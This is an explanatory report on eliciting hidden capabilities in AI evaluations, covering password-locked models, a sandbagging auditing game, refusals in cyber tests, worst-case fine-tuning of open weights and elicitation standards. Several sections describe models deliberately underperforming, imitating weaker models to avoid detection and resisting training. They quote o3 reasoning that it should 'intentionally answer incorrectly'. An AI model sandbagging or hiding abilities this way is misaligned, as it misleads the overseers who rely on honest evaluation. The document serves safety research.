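In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt would make it perform well. A prompt is not reasonable if it supplies the capability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt can ask a model to translate like a professional, but it can't include a French dictionary.

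Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, ask instead what the model could practically have produced before training, given a limited amount of sampling and search. They add "practically" because a language model gives almost every string of words some probability, so hardly any answer is strictly impossible. On their account, training reveals an ability when it makes a rare answer common, and creates one when it lets the model produce answers it couldn't practically have produced before.

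The type of training does not settle which has happened. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate examples, while in reinforcement learning it gets rewards for good answers of its own. It is tempting to think that imitation only brings out old abilities and that reinforcement discovers new ones. But examples from a stronger model can contain new knowledge, and reinforcement learning often keeps the model close to its original behaviour. In that case, the ideal result of the training is

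q(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

where p₀(y) is the probability of answer y before training, q(y) its probability afterwards, R(y) its reward, and β the strength of the pull towards the original behaviour.

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 22,000. A model that was right once in 1,000 attempts will be right 96% of the time, even though training only reweighted answers it could already give. If it was right once in a billion attempts, it will still be right only about once in 45,000.

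### How to tell the two apart

If a model fails to translate French but translates it fluently after training on one sentence, it must have known French already, because one sentence contains too little of the language to learn it from. If it needs 50,000 sentences, it may have learned French from them.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain why one example can be enough. "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4" or for "a simple addition problem". A model that can give either answer only needs to find out which one the evaluator wants. To measure how much a model learns from its training examples, they use

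excess description length = sum over the examples of (loss before training on the example − final loss on new examples)

The loss is the number of bits it takes to specify the correct answer, given the model's predictions. Suppose two models start at a loss of 6 bits per example and end at 1. One drops to 1 bit after a single example, so it absorbs 5 bits. The other improves steadily over 1,000 examples and absorbs about 2,500 bits. Their final losses are the same, but the second model probably had much more to learn.

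Donoway and colleagues found support for this reading. When they first taught models a skill such as multiplication, a later task that used it required 10 to 100 times less information. *Bits That Count* reports the same contrast across several families of models. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 400 bytes, which leaves little room for new knowledge.

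When training on a few examples quickly raises a model's score, the model may only have learned to write its answers in the right format, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring just the answer itself. An evaluator could also train a copy of the model on the same examples with the answers shuffled, so that the copy could learn the format but not the task.

One example can also contain everything the model needs. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained models on a single winning game of noughts and crosses, after which most of them won nearly every game. Their opponent always played the same way, so they could win by repeating the moves from that one game. The evaluator therefore has to check what the examples contain. If the French model correctly translates words that appear in none of its training sentences, it did not learn those words from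 those sentences.

Gains on untrained tasks suggest that training removed a general obstacle. If training on chemistry questions raises a model's score in law, the model probably did not learn law from those questions. But the obstacle may be something other than withheld effort. Taylor and colleagues knew that their reference model was not withholding effort, yet training it on one programming example raised its score on a set of reasoning tasks by 10 percentage points.

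As with hints, the evaluator can give the same help to a comparison model that lacks the ability. If only the tested model improves, it probably had some of the ability beforehand. The comparison model should be about as good at learning in general, since a stronger model may improve more from the same examples.

### Models with a password

To test whether training can recover a hidden ability, researchers need a model they know is hiding one. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training open models, mostly with about 7 billion parameters, to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried different methods of restoring the good performance without the password, and measured how much each recovered by comparing the results with the model's performance when given the password.

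The tasks were programming problems, mathematics problems, criticism of faulty code and multiple-choice questions. For the tasks that required long answers, training on a single good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single-letter answer conveys little information and is easy to memorise. Training in one subject usually restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

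Poor demonstrations worked less well. Models trained on a mediocre model's answers outperformed that model, but often stayed far below what they could do with the password, no matter how many demonstrations they saw. Even training on the weak model's answers slightly raised scores on two of the four tasks. Those answers were no better than what the locked models already produced, so training itself can weaken a lock slightly.

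Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the models saw no good demonstrations and learned only whether their own answers were correct. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and code criticism, as long as the locked model was sometimes right. It did worse in mathematics when the locked model imitated a model that almost never solved a problem, and it failed when the locked model produced random text. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers per round and trained on the best 64. At a success rate of 1%, a round yields about six correct answers to learn from, but at 0.01%, 94% of rounds yield none.

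The locks may have been unusually easy to break, because the researchers added them by fine-tuning after the models' main training. They checked this with very small models on a toy task. Models that had the lock from the start took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that learned the task before getting the lock. A model might also hide an ability in a more complicated way than checking for a password.

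Later researchers have built locked models that are harder to unlock and tried more ways to unlock them. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) introduced a new way to build locked models. They report in their summary that fine-tuning worked best, that showing worked examples in the prompt did reasonably well, and that activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals while it runs, did not work.

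*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) has since reported better results for steering. One form of steering matched fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions in 11 locked models, and it also recovered hidden programming ability in three models specialised for code. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so it seems less likely than fine-tuning to create a new ability. Fine-tuning remains the most widely adopted method, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026).

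### An auditing game

In practice, an evaluator has no password and does not know whether a model is hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, recreated this situation with two teams. A red team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on at least one test. It gave some of the others harmless but suspicious habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team had to find the underperformers.

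Without training the models, the blue team classified only one of the five correctly. Prompts designed to bring out better performance were unreliable. When the team could train the models, it classified two correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

Training on one correct demonstration from a test was enough to restore the full hidden performance of both underperforming models. The blue team caught one of them, Cedar, this way. It missed the other, Oak, because Oak underperformed only on a set of cyberattack exercises and the team ran out of time to train it on them.

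Honest models improved too. One gained 10 points on hard science questions, and the blue team wrongly continued to suspect it. The size of a gain can also mislead. On the cyberattack exercises, the password raised Oak's score by 13 points and a single demonstration raised it by about 35, so most of the demonstration's gain came from something other than the ability that the password protected. Some of that gain may not have been real, because the researchers kept whichever stage of training scored best on the test, which inflates the result just as keeping the best of 20 prompts does.

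Training on other tests helped with Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but barely changed Oak's score on the cyberattack exercises. The Oak result differs from what Greenblatt and colleagues found, probably because their models were holding back in every subject they were trained on. Oak was not holding back on the other tests, so training on those had nothing to correct. Evaluators should therefore train a model on the kind of task where they suspect it is holding back.

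Taylor and colleagues distinguish detecting underperformance from removing it. An evaluator needs to avoid false alarms when accusing a model of hiding an ability, but one who only wants to know how well the model can perform can use the higher score without knowing why the earlier one was low. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training to developers for now, but caution that they tested few models and that both underperformers came from the same original model.

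### OpenAI's worst-case test

In 2025 OpenAI used fine-tuning to estimate how dangerous its model gpt-oss could become once anyone could download the weights. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the ability to build such a model from scratch. They trained one version of gpt-oss to stop refusing harmful requests, and others to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

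They compared these versions with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged below "High", its threshold for a significant increase in the risk of severe harm. They also compared the versions with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but did not fine-tune those. The second comparison therefore understates what an attacker could already get from other open models, and probably overstates how much gpt-oss would add.

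In biology, training raised scores substantially. Most of the improvement came from ending refusals and giving the model a web browser, so only a smaller part could come from new biological skill. On one test, the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer. Even after training, gpt-oss beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by one point.

In cybersecurity, training made little difference. The original model had never refused these tasks, and browsing rarely helped. Scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and no model completed any simulated network attack without hints. Most failures came from weak general skills, such as managing time and using tools.

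Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance what was possible. OpenAI released gpt-oss after its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and found that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

An attacker with the weights could do the same training as the evaluators, so for this purpose it does not matter whether training reveals an ability or creates one. The estimate does depend on whether the evaluators tried as hard as an attacker would. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their scaffolds simple, so an attacker with better data and scaffolds might exceed their "worst case".

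### Refusals

Dynamic assessment assumes that a child will try once she understands the task. When children had stopped trying, Feuerstein had an examiner encourage them. Encouragement may have little effect on a model whose developer has trained it to refuse.

In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025), Wynne and Ududec examined the logs of nine models that each tried 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times, for a total of 6,390 attempts. In at least 30% of its attempts, one model did not engage with the task. It kept replying that it could not comply, typically by entering the refusal in the tool for submitting answers. It used that tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The scoring software counted the attempts in which it did not engage as failures.

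Other models started and then gave up, declaring the task impossible or telling the user what to do. These soft refusals are harder to interpret, because a model may also give up when it has no other approach to try.

Wynne and Ududec counted a task as solved if a model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. Under this rule, refusals lower a score more when they are concentrated on particular tasks than when they are spread randomly across attempts. Suppose a model would succeed in 20% of genuine attempts at every task. Without refusals, it would solve about 89% of the tasks. If it refused 30% of attempts at random, it would still solve 78%. If it always refused the same 30% of tasks, it would solve 62%, and the evaluator would learn nothing about its ability on those tasks.

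Evaluators can avoid much of this by testing a version that does not refuse. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* that AISI ran some of its recent cyber tests with the misuse filters disabled. But removing refusals does not help with a model that answers wrongly on purpose. Taylor and colleagues trained their models not to refuse, and refusals fell almost to zero. Neither underperforming model improved, however, and scores on most tests got worse.

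### Deliberate underperformance

A deliberate mistake is usually harder to spot in the log than a refusal, because it can look like an honest mistake. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which o3's written reasoning said that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions, and continued, "So we should intentionally answer incorrectly". Evaluators cannot count on finding such a statement. The underperforming models in the auditing game had learned to imitate a weaker model directly, and the blue team could not reliably identify them from their transcripts.

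In *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, Redwood Research also discusses whether a model could resist being trained to show an ability.

When effort is in doubt, a genuine success is still good evidence of ability, but the evaluator can learn much less from a failure or from the measured response to help. Tools, better instructions and larger budgets only give a model the opportunity to do well. A score may level off as the budget grows because the model has stopped trying. With graded hints, a model could hold back until the fourth hint and then succeed, and the evaluator would wrongly record that it needed the hints.

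Changes to the model itself depend less on its cooperation. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2025) proposed adding random noise to a model's weights. Noise contains no knowledge of the task, so if it really improves performance, it must have disrupted something that was holding the model back. Taylor and colleagues found the effect too weak to rely on. At the best noise level, scores rose by an average of 9% on tasks where a model was underperforming and 4% on tasks where it was not. Some of both increases probably comes from picking the best level.

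Training on correct demonstrations of the suspect task has the best record so far. An evaluator could give graded hints before and after a small amount of this training, using different tasks of the same kind, and do the same with a comparison model. If the tested model needed four hints before training and one afterwards, while the comparison model still needed four, the original hint score probably understated what the tested model could do. Nobody appears to have tried this, so it is an inference from the experiments with locked models and from dynamic assessment.

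Fine-tuning on demonstrations requires someone who can demonstrate the task well. Human experts can do so for many dangerous tasks, but not for those beyond their own ability. For those tasks, evaluators could instead reward the model's own successes, but this works only if the model sometimes succeeds.

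## Whether assisted performance predicts what models later do unaided

A safety case has to hold for months after a developer releases a model. During that time, users get better at using the model, and developers release stronger ones. Scores measured with help would be much more useful if they gave early warning of either change.

Assisted performance might predict later performance in two ways. The same-model claim is that success with help today predicts what users will get from the same model once they have learned to use it. The successor claim is that later models will solve alone the tasks that today's model solves only with help.

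To test the same-model claim, evaluators could score a model with and without help at release, leave its weights unchanged, and a year later record the best unaided results anyone has achieved on the same tasks. The results would support the claim only if the assisted scores improved on a prediction made from the original unaided scores. To test the successor claim, evaluators could record how much help each task needs now and then give the tasks to later models without help. The tasks that needed the least help should be the first ones later models solve, even among tasks that looked equally hard by other measures. Nobody appears to have published either test, so the evidence comes from results collected for other purposes.

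### Gains from the same model after release

US AISI and UK AISI (2024), then the American and British governments' AI safety institutes, tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. They expected users to find more techniques that would improve its performance. They also retested some older models on Cybench, the set of 40 security tasks. Their second report, published a month later on OpenAI's o1, gave new scores for the same models (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

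The original June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% of the tasks in Zhang and colleagues' unguided test. It averaged 25.3% per attempt in the November report and 26.2% in the December one. OpenAI's o1-preview rose from 10.0% in the unguided test to 25.8% in both reports. Another research group's agent scored 20% using the same version of o1-preview, according to Princeton HAL's *Cybench Leaderboard*.

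The American institute, which ran these tests, gave the models up to 100 messages per attempt, compared with the 15 steps Zhang and colleagues allowed. It also gave them more tools and fixed bugs in some of the tasks. The extra steps probably mattered a lot, since limiting the models to 15 messages lowered their scores considerably. More memory alone did not help Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 15.0% of the tasks when Zhang and colleagues gave it its whole history instead of its last three steps.

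Zhang and colleagues' guided runs partly predicted this improvement. Across all their scaffolds, the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved eight tasks alone and three more only with guidance: the login page with one-time passwords, Back to the Past (finding a secret in a project's old version history), and Unbreakable. By December the same model, with the institute's agent and ten attempts at each task, had solved 13 tasks alone. The five new ones were two of the three that had needed guidance and three of the 29 it had never solved. If those five had been distributed at random among the 32 tasks, at least two would have been guided tasks about 6% of the time. This is some evidence for the same-model claim, but it rests on one model and three guided tasks.

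The gain is larger in coding. SWE-bench Verified tests whether agents can fix real problems that users reported in software projects. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with a simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public scaffold for that model. The best scaffolds typically use more computing time and build in knowledge of the benchmark. The paper does not say which version of the model produced each score, so some of the gap may be due to Anthropic's upgrade. The same confusion arose in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that two versions had that name and the later one was much stronger.

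A fixed model can also do much better or worse depending on which scaffold users adopt. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran one model on 33 Cybench tasks with five scaffolds, and it solved between 7 and 15 tasks depending on the scaffold. Most of the researchers work for the company that sells the model, but that company's established scaffold came last, so the spread is unlikely to be advertising. Runs with four of the scaffolds solved 17 different tasks in total. This does not establish that different scaffolds suit different tasks, because four runs with a single scaffold would also have solved more tasks than one run by luck.

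All these results support the premise of the same-model claim, that people get more out of a model as they learn to use it. Apart from those on the three Cybench tasks, the results don't show that a score with help would have predicted the size of that improvement.

### Which Cybench tasks later models solved

There seems to be no published comparison between the tasks that needed guidance in 2024 and the tasks later models solved without it, but the task-by-task results are enough for a rough one. Without guidance, 32 of the 40 tasks were not solved by any of the eight models Zhang and colleagues tested, with any scaffold. With guidance, models solved three of those 32, the same three as before. By December 2024, o1 had solved ten of the 32 without guidance.

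| Tasks no model had solved unguided | Later solved by o1 unguided |
|---|---|
| Guidance had unlocked the task | 2 of 3 |
| Guidance had not unlocked it | 8 of 29 |
| Models had answered at least a quarter of the subtask questions | 6 of 17 |
| Models had answered less than a quarter | 4 of 15 |
| Fastest human team took 75 minutes or less | 10 of 16 |
| Fastest human team took longer | 0 of 16 |

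o1 solved two of the three guided tasks, a higher rate than on the rest, as the successor claim predicts. But with only three guided tasks, a result at least this good would happen by chance about 22% of the time. Human solve times predicted o1's results far better: all its successes were among the 16 of the 32 tasks with the shortest times. Unbreakable, the guided task that o1 failed, had taken the fastest team just over two hours. Guided scores are worth collecting for this purpose only if they predict better than human times do, and three tasks are too few to show that.

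At least one earlier model also solved seven of the ten tasks with the institute's agent, so most of o1's new successes were not due to the new model. Only o1 solved the other three, all in cryptography, and guidance had not led to a solution for any of them. One of the seven was a forensics task that the fastest human team had solved in four minutes. Zhang and colleagues' models had failed it with and without guidance, but in December every model solved it in at least 70% of attempts. The earlier failures probably had more to do with the agent or the test than with missing knowledge, so hints did not address the cause.

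Partial credit for subtasks, averaged over the eight models, barely predicted which tasks models later solved unaided. Subtask scores do separate models and tasks better than whole-task scores, which are mostly zero, as Zhang and colleagues point out. But none of the eight models answered any questions correctly on a task called Delulu, which o1 later solved in all ten attempts. On another task, Labyrinth Linguist, they answered almost half the questions correctly, yet no model had solved it by December.

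Over a longer period, the successor claim becomes trivially true on this benchmark, because later models solved every task, including those that had needed guidance. TakeOverBench, a website that tracks dangerous capabilities, lists scores of 38% for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. By May 2026, AI World was reporting 100% for Claude Mythos Preview. Only the order in which models solved the tasks could support the claim, and establishing that order would take task-level results from the models released in between.

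Failure with help can also be a poor guide. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by the research organisation RAND in which people helped by 2025 AI models almost never solved the harder security challenges. When the researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's coding agent, the models solved each one in under an hour with little guidance. The first study measured how much AI helped people, not how a model responds to hints. Still, anyone who concluded from it that the challenges would stay beyond AI's reach for years would have been wrong within about a year.

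### A forecast for January 2026

The AI Security Institute has suggested that elicitation experiments could be a cheap way to forecast what later models will do. It presents the idea as promising but gives no results. Pimpale and colleagues' forecast does not test the idea directly, but it gives a numerical estimate of how far ahead a well-elicited model might be.

They first fitted a straight line to the ratings of the best models over time. The ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They then used an S-shaped curve to turn ratings into benchmark scores:

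score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × rating + b)))

where a and b are constants chosen to fit past results. For the "low-elicitation" forecast they used only their own results with a simple scaffold, and for the "high-elicitation" forecast they added the best public scores.

Pimpale and colleagues predicted that by January 2026, agents with little elicitation would reach 54% on SWE-bench Verified and the best agents 87%. They expected the best agents to reach 90% around March 2026 and agents with the simple scaffold to get there in January 2028. If those dates were right, good elicitation would have given nearly two years' warning. On Cybench, the predicted dates for 90% were December 2026 and June 2027, a gap of only six months. They think this gap was smaller because people had put much less effort into elicitation there.

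Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored about 81% on SWE-bench Verified, among the highest scores at the time. That is 6 points below the high forecast and 27 above the low one. Progress on Cybench was faster than expected. The forecasts for January 2026 were 55% and 66%, and Sonnet 4.5 had already reached 55% in September 2025. Mythos Preview scored 100% at least seven months before the date Pimpale and colleagues thought most likely for 90%, close to the early end of their 95% interval (April 2026 to April 2029).

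The 81% result does not clearly match the conditions of either forecast. The low forecast assumed a particular scaffold, with at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens, and no extra computing time for reasoning. Developers have since trained models to reason at length by default, so a plain prompt now achieves some of what used to require an elaborate scaffold. Pimpale and colleagues warned that this change could make their forecasts too low. The change also loosely fits the successor claim, since help that once came from outside became part of the model.

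But even a perfect forecast would have given the claim little support. The forecast predicts average scores from release dates, and steady progress would produce the same averages whichever tasks models solved first. A direct test would use each task's result with help to predict when models will solve that task unaided.

### Why the comparison with children is only partial

Vygotsky claimed that a child will do alone tomorrow what she can do with help today. His claim is about one learner whose abilities are still maturing, whereas a released model's weights are fixed. Under the same-model claim, the people and software around the model improve. Under the successor claim, a developer trains a new system, perhaps with different data and methods, which is more like using one pupil's answers with hints to predict which questions next year's class will answer alone.

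Such a prediction could still work if the same questions were hard for everyone. Human solving times predicted o1's successes well, which suggests that the order of difficulty is at least partly the same for people and models. The order of tasks by how much help they need may vary more between models. Cui and Sachan found that the questions models solved only with examples overlapped less across models than the questions they solved alone. A newer model is also not guaranteed to keep every ability of the one before it. On the login page, o1 succeeded in one of ten attempts, compared with three for o1-preview and four for the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though chance could explain differences that small.

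Developers can also change the order in which models become able to solve tasks. They may train a new model on the kind of task its predecessor failed, or its training data may include published solutions. In either case, the new model's success is weak evidence of whether the earlier model was close to solving the task. Evaluators could reduce the second problem by keeping their tasks private.

In children, tests with help tend to add the most information when unaided scores are near zero. This may carry over in part to AI models, whose evaluators often face such scores. UK AISI reports that no model could complete its expert-level security tasks before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview now succeeds on them 73% of the time. Testing models with graded hints in 2024 might have given some warning of this improvement. Cybench's guidance was too weak for that purpose, because guided models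 also failed 29 of the 32 tasks that went unsolved without guidance.

Predictions can also fade. In Gellert and Elbro's first study, this took about a year. With models, there is nothing left to predict once they have solved every task. Cybench scores rose from 17.5% to 100% in less than two years, so an evaluator who wants to test the successor claim needs some tasks that models will still fail several releases from now.

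## How much help an evaluation standard should require

The European Union has one of the most detailed public rules on how hard evaluators must try to draw out a model's abilities. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), developers of the most advanced general-purpose models promise to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. They must minimise the risk that they miss a model's abilities or that the model underperforms on purpose. At a minimum, they must match the elicitation that relevant misusers could achieve, and give the model the kinds of scaffold and tools it will have in ordinary use.

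Under the Code, evaluators should also have enough computing power for long runs and reruns, engineers to fix bugs and refusals that lower scores, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool that helps developers show they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's power to enforce the Act's rules on these models was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

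### What companies promise and report

Anthropic's rule has become less specific over time. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the company's first policy, in 2023, set aside 1% of computing for elicitation. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this with a general requirement to match the efforts it expected from potential adversaries, because it had found that specific methods go out of date. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the version in force since July has no specific rule on elicitation. Anthropic now promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case that its models are dangerous, and to publish its evidence in a risk report every three to six months.

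Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says the company aims to apply "appropriate" scaffolding, computing and other enhancements, so that its tests cover the systems people are likely to build with a model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it remains the foundation of the company's approach. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reports that OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI can also act before it has confirmed that a model has a capability. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming Astra model. Weak elicitation does less damage if a company adds safeguards whenever it cannot rule out a capability and doesn't treat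 a poor score as enough to rule it out.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the published frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025 (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). One of their 65 criteria was whether a company justifies that its elicitation is thorough enough to match realistic attackers. OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, and five companies 0%. OpenAI's score means that it described its methods well, but doesn't measure how much of a model's ability those methods bring out. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy that was scored.

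Companies' reported practices are also uneven. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight companies' reports on their models with the EU's rule. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described several elicitation methods, such as extra attempts, tools and prompts revised after failures. However, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 did not specify which tests used its custom training, scaffolds and prompts. The comparison found no mention of elicitation for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

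California requires large developers to publish their frameworks. According to Stelling and colleagues, the state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear. Such a law may discourage specific promises, because it is easier to tell when a company has broken a promise to use 1% of its computing for elicitation than a promise to make a significant effort. The US federal government has its own framework for testing leading models, but officials would not release details, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell how much elicitation it involves.

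These rules combine three possible standards. A standard could require evaluators to use a set list of methods, to match the help that likely misusers could supply, or to keep adding help until the score stops rising.

### Requiring a list of methods

A standard that lists the required elicitation techniques is easy to check. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its original policy and found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. It judged the risk of having substantially underestimated its models to be low (Anthropic, 2026). A rule that only asked for "appropriate" elicitation would have made the omission harder to notice.

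But evaluators can use all the methods on a list and still use them badly. On Cybench, o1-preview's score more than doubled when the US AI Safety Institute improved on Zhang and colleagues' set-up. Both set-ups would have met a checklist that named scaffolds, tools and prompts.

Fixed rules can also interfere with good elicitation. Anthropic's original policy required new evaluations every three months, and the company once finished three days late because its staff were still improving their elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush.

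The EU's Code lists computing time, rate limits, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompts only as examples. It introduces them with "such as", while its glossary reserves "including" for lists that signatories must treat as a minimum. A developer could therefore probably leave out fine-tuning and still comply, as long as its other methods were state of the art.

A list of requirements seems most useful as a minimum. It can prevent careless omissions, such as a missing tool or an unreported budget, but following it doesn't prove that evaluators have tried hard enough.

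### Matching the people who might misuse a model

In *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, Joshua Clymer explains how a test could show that people will not get a dangerous performance out of a model. The developer hires a team to stand in for the people it is worried about. If the team is better at elicitation than the people it stands in for and still fails, those people will probably fail too.

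Clymer gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The team probably outnumbers all the terrorists who might try, and its members are probably more skilled. It can't outdo everyone who works on AI in the open, but it can use any better scaffold they publish, just as the terrorists can. To judge such a test, a regulator compares the labour and skills of the two groups, which is much easier than finding a model's maximum capability.

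Evaluators would find it harder to match a stronger attacker. The security rules in the European Commission's Code define one type of attacker as having about ten experienced professionals, several months and a budget of up to €1 million. If "several months" means three, the group can put in about 650 working days between them. Evaluators with 20 business days would need more than 30 people to do as much work.

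Money for computing matters too. If the group spent a tenth of its budget on computing, it could afford about 10,000 attempts at the roughly $10 that AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost on average. A model that succeeds once in 2,000 attempts would then almost certainly succeed at least once. An evaluator who made 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of seeing no success at all. (The group would benefit less if a failed attempt alerted its target.)

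Evaluators can make up for this by using a model that does not refuse, fine-tuning it, and reusing methods from earlier tests. They may still fall short. Google DeepMind acknowledges that other people may put significantly more effort into elicitation than it does when assessing risk, so it tries to make its tests conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it also uses its own progress as evidence because it does not expect anyone to work much harder on that than it does.

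The standard also has to change as elicitation gets easier. Ten of the twelve companies in Stelling and colleagues' study scored 10% or less on tracking outside changes, such as attackers' growing abilities or the falling cost of elicitation.

A child like Olivia may not get the help at school that she gets in a test, whereas people who want a dangerous result from a model will give it all the help they can. An evaluator who tries to match the help misusers would give therefore can't dismiss a success with hints just because ordinary users wouldn't provide them. She still has to ask whether a misuser would know what is in the hints.

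### Why public weights weaken the argument

Clymer's argument applies when neither the model nor the ways of using it change. In practice, those methods improve, but a developer that keeps the weights secure can repeat its tests every few months and add safeguards if the results get worse.

A developer that publishes the weights loses this second chance because it can't recall the copies. Its team would have to match what everyone who will ever work on the model could get it to do, including with methods that nobody has invented yet. Clymer thinks a developer probably can't find a substitute for the whole research community.

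Publishing a model's weights also removes the evaluators' other advantages, because attackers can then fine-tune the model and train away its refusals too. Barnett and Thiergart point out that if a safety case depends on evaluators having better access than attackers, it also depends on keeping the weights secure.

For open models, a standard should require fine-tuning by a strong team, as in OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, and a margin for later improvements. The right size for that margin is hard to determine. Anthropic once promised a sixfold margin in compute between the model it tested and a dangerous one, but dropped the figure because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to support it.

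### Whether an evaluation can set an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that no evaluation can set an upper bound on what a model can do, but Clymer defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces such a bound.

They disagree less than this suggests, because Clymer's bound covers only what a model will do in a particular setting with particular users. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is enough for assessing misuse. Even if a model had a dangerous ability that nobody would find, the test would still assess misuse correctly.

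The remaining disagreement is about practice. Barnett and Thiergart thought in 2024 that evaluations were extremely likely to miss important threats or underestimate models. They also saw no good way to know what the strongest states can do, since that information is secret. Their one reassurance was that a state might find it easier to carry out an attack with its own experts than to get useful help from a weaker model. This is less reassuring now that Claude Mythos Preview usually succeeds at AISI's expert-level security tasks.

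### Continuing until more help stops raising the score

Some companies' policies suggest a more demanding standard. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full capability elicitation as a feature these policies share, meaning that the companies intend not to underestimate what their models can do. Taken literally, this would require evaluators to keep adding help until more of it made no difference to the model's performance.

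The standard can't apply to hints, because enough hints would give away the solution. It makes more sense for tools, scaffolds and computing time, though in AISI's tests many scores were still rising at the largest budget tested.

A rule that lets evaluators stop improving the scaffold once the score stops rising also rewards imprecise measurement. Suppose a new scaffold raises a model's true success rate from 50% to 55%. With 100 runs on each scaffold, an evaluator has only about a one in ten chance of finding a statistically significant improvement, so she would usually conclude that the score had stopped rising. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, she would need nearly 1,600 runs on each. A developer could therefore finish early by making fewer runs.

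The developer could also choose which methods to try last. If three new prompts make no difference, the score appears to have levelled off, even though a debugger might have raised it by 30 points. A regulator using this standard would have to specify the methods, the number of runs and the smallest improvement that counts. Even then, the result would cover only methods that people already knew.

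### When the threat is the model itself

If the worry is that a model will act on its own, evaluators have to find out what it could do if it tried, not just get more out of it than human misusers could.

Clymer discusses two ways for evaluators to argue that they have found out what a model can do. One is to prompt a model trained only to be helpful, and argue that this training removed the habits that would make it underperform. The argument is plausible if the habit is a general reluctance to do harm, which would show up throughout the training. It is less plausible if the model holds back only on a few important tests.

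Developers can also fine-tune the model on the dangerous tasks, but there may be too few of these. Suppose a developer has ten, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five, which include secretly cooperating with another AI system. A model that holds back only on that task would not be trained on it, so its ability could stay hidden. In the auditing game, Oak's skill at cyberattacks stayed hidden after training on other tests for the same reason.

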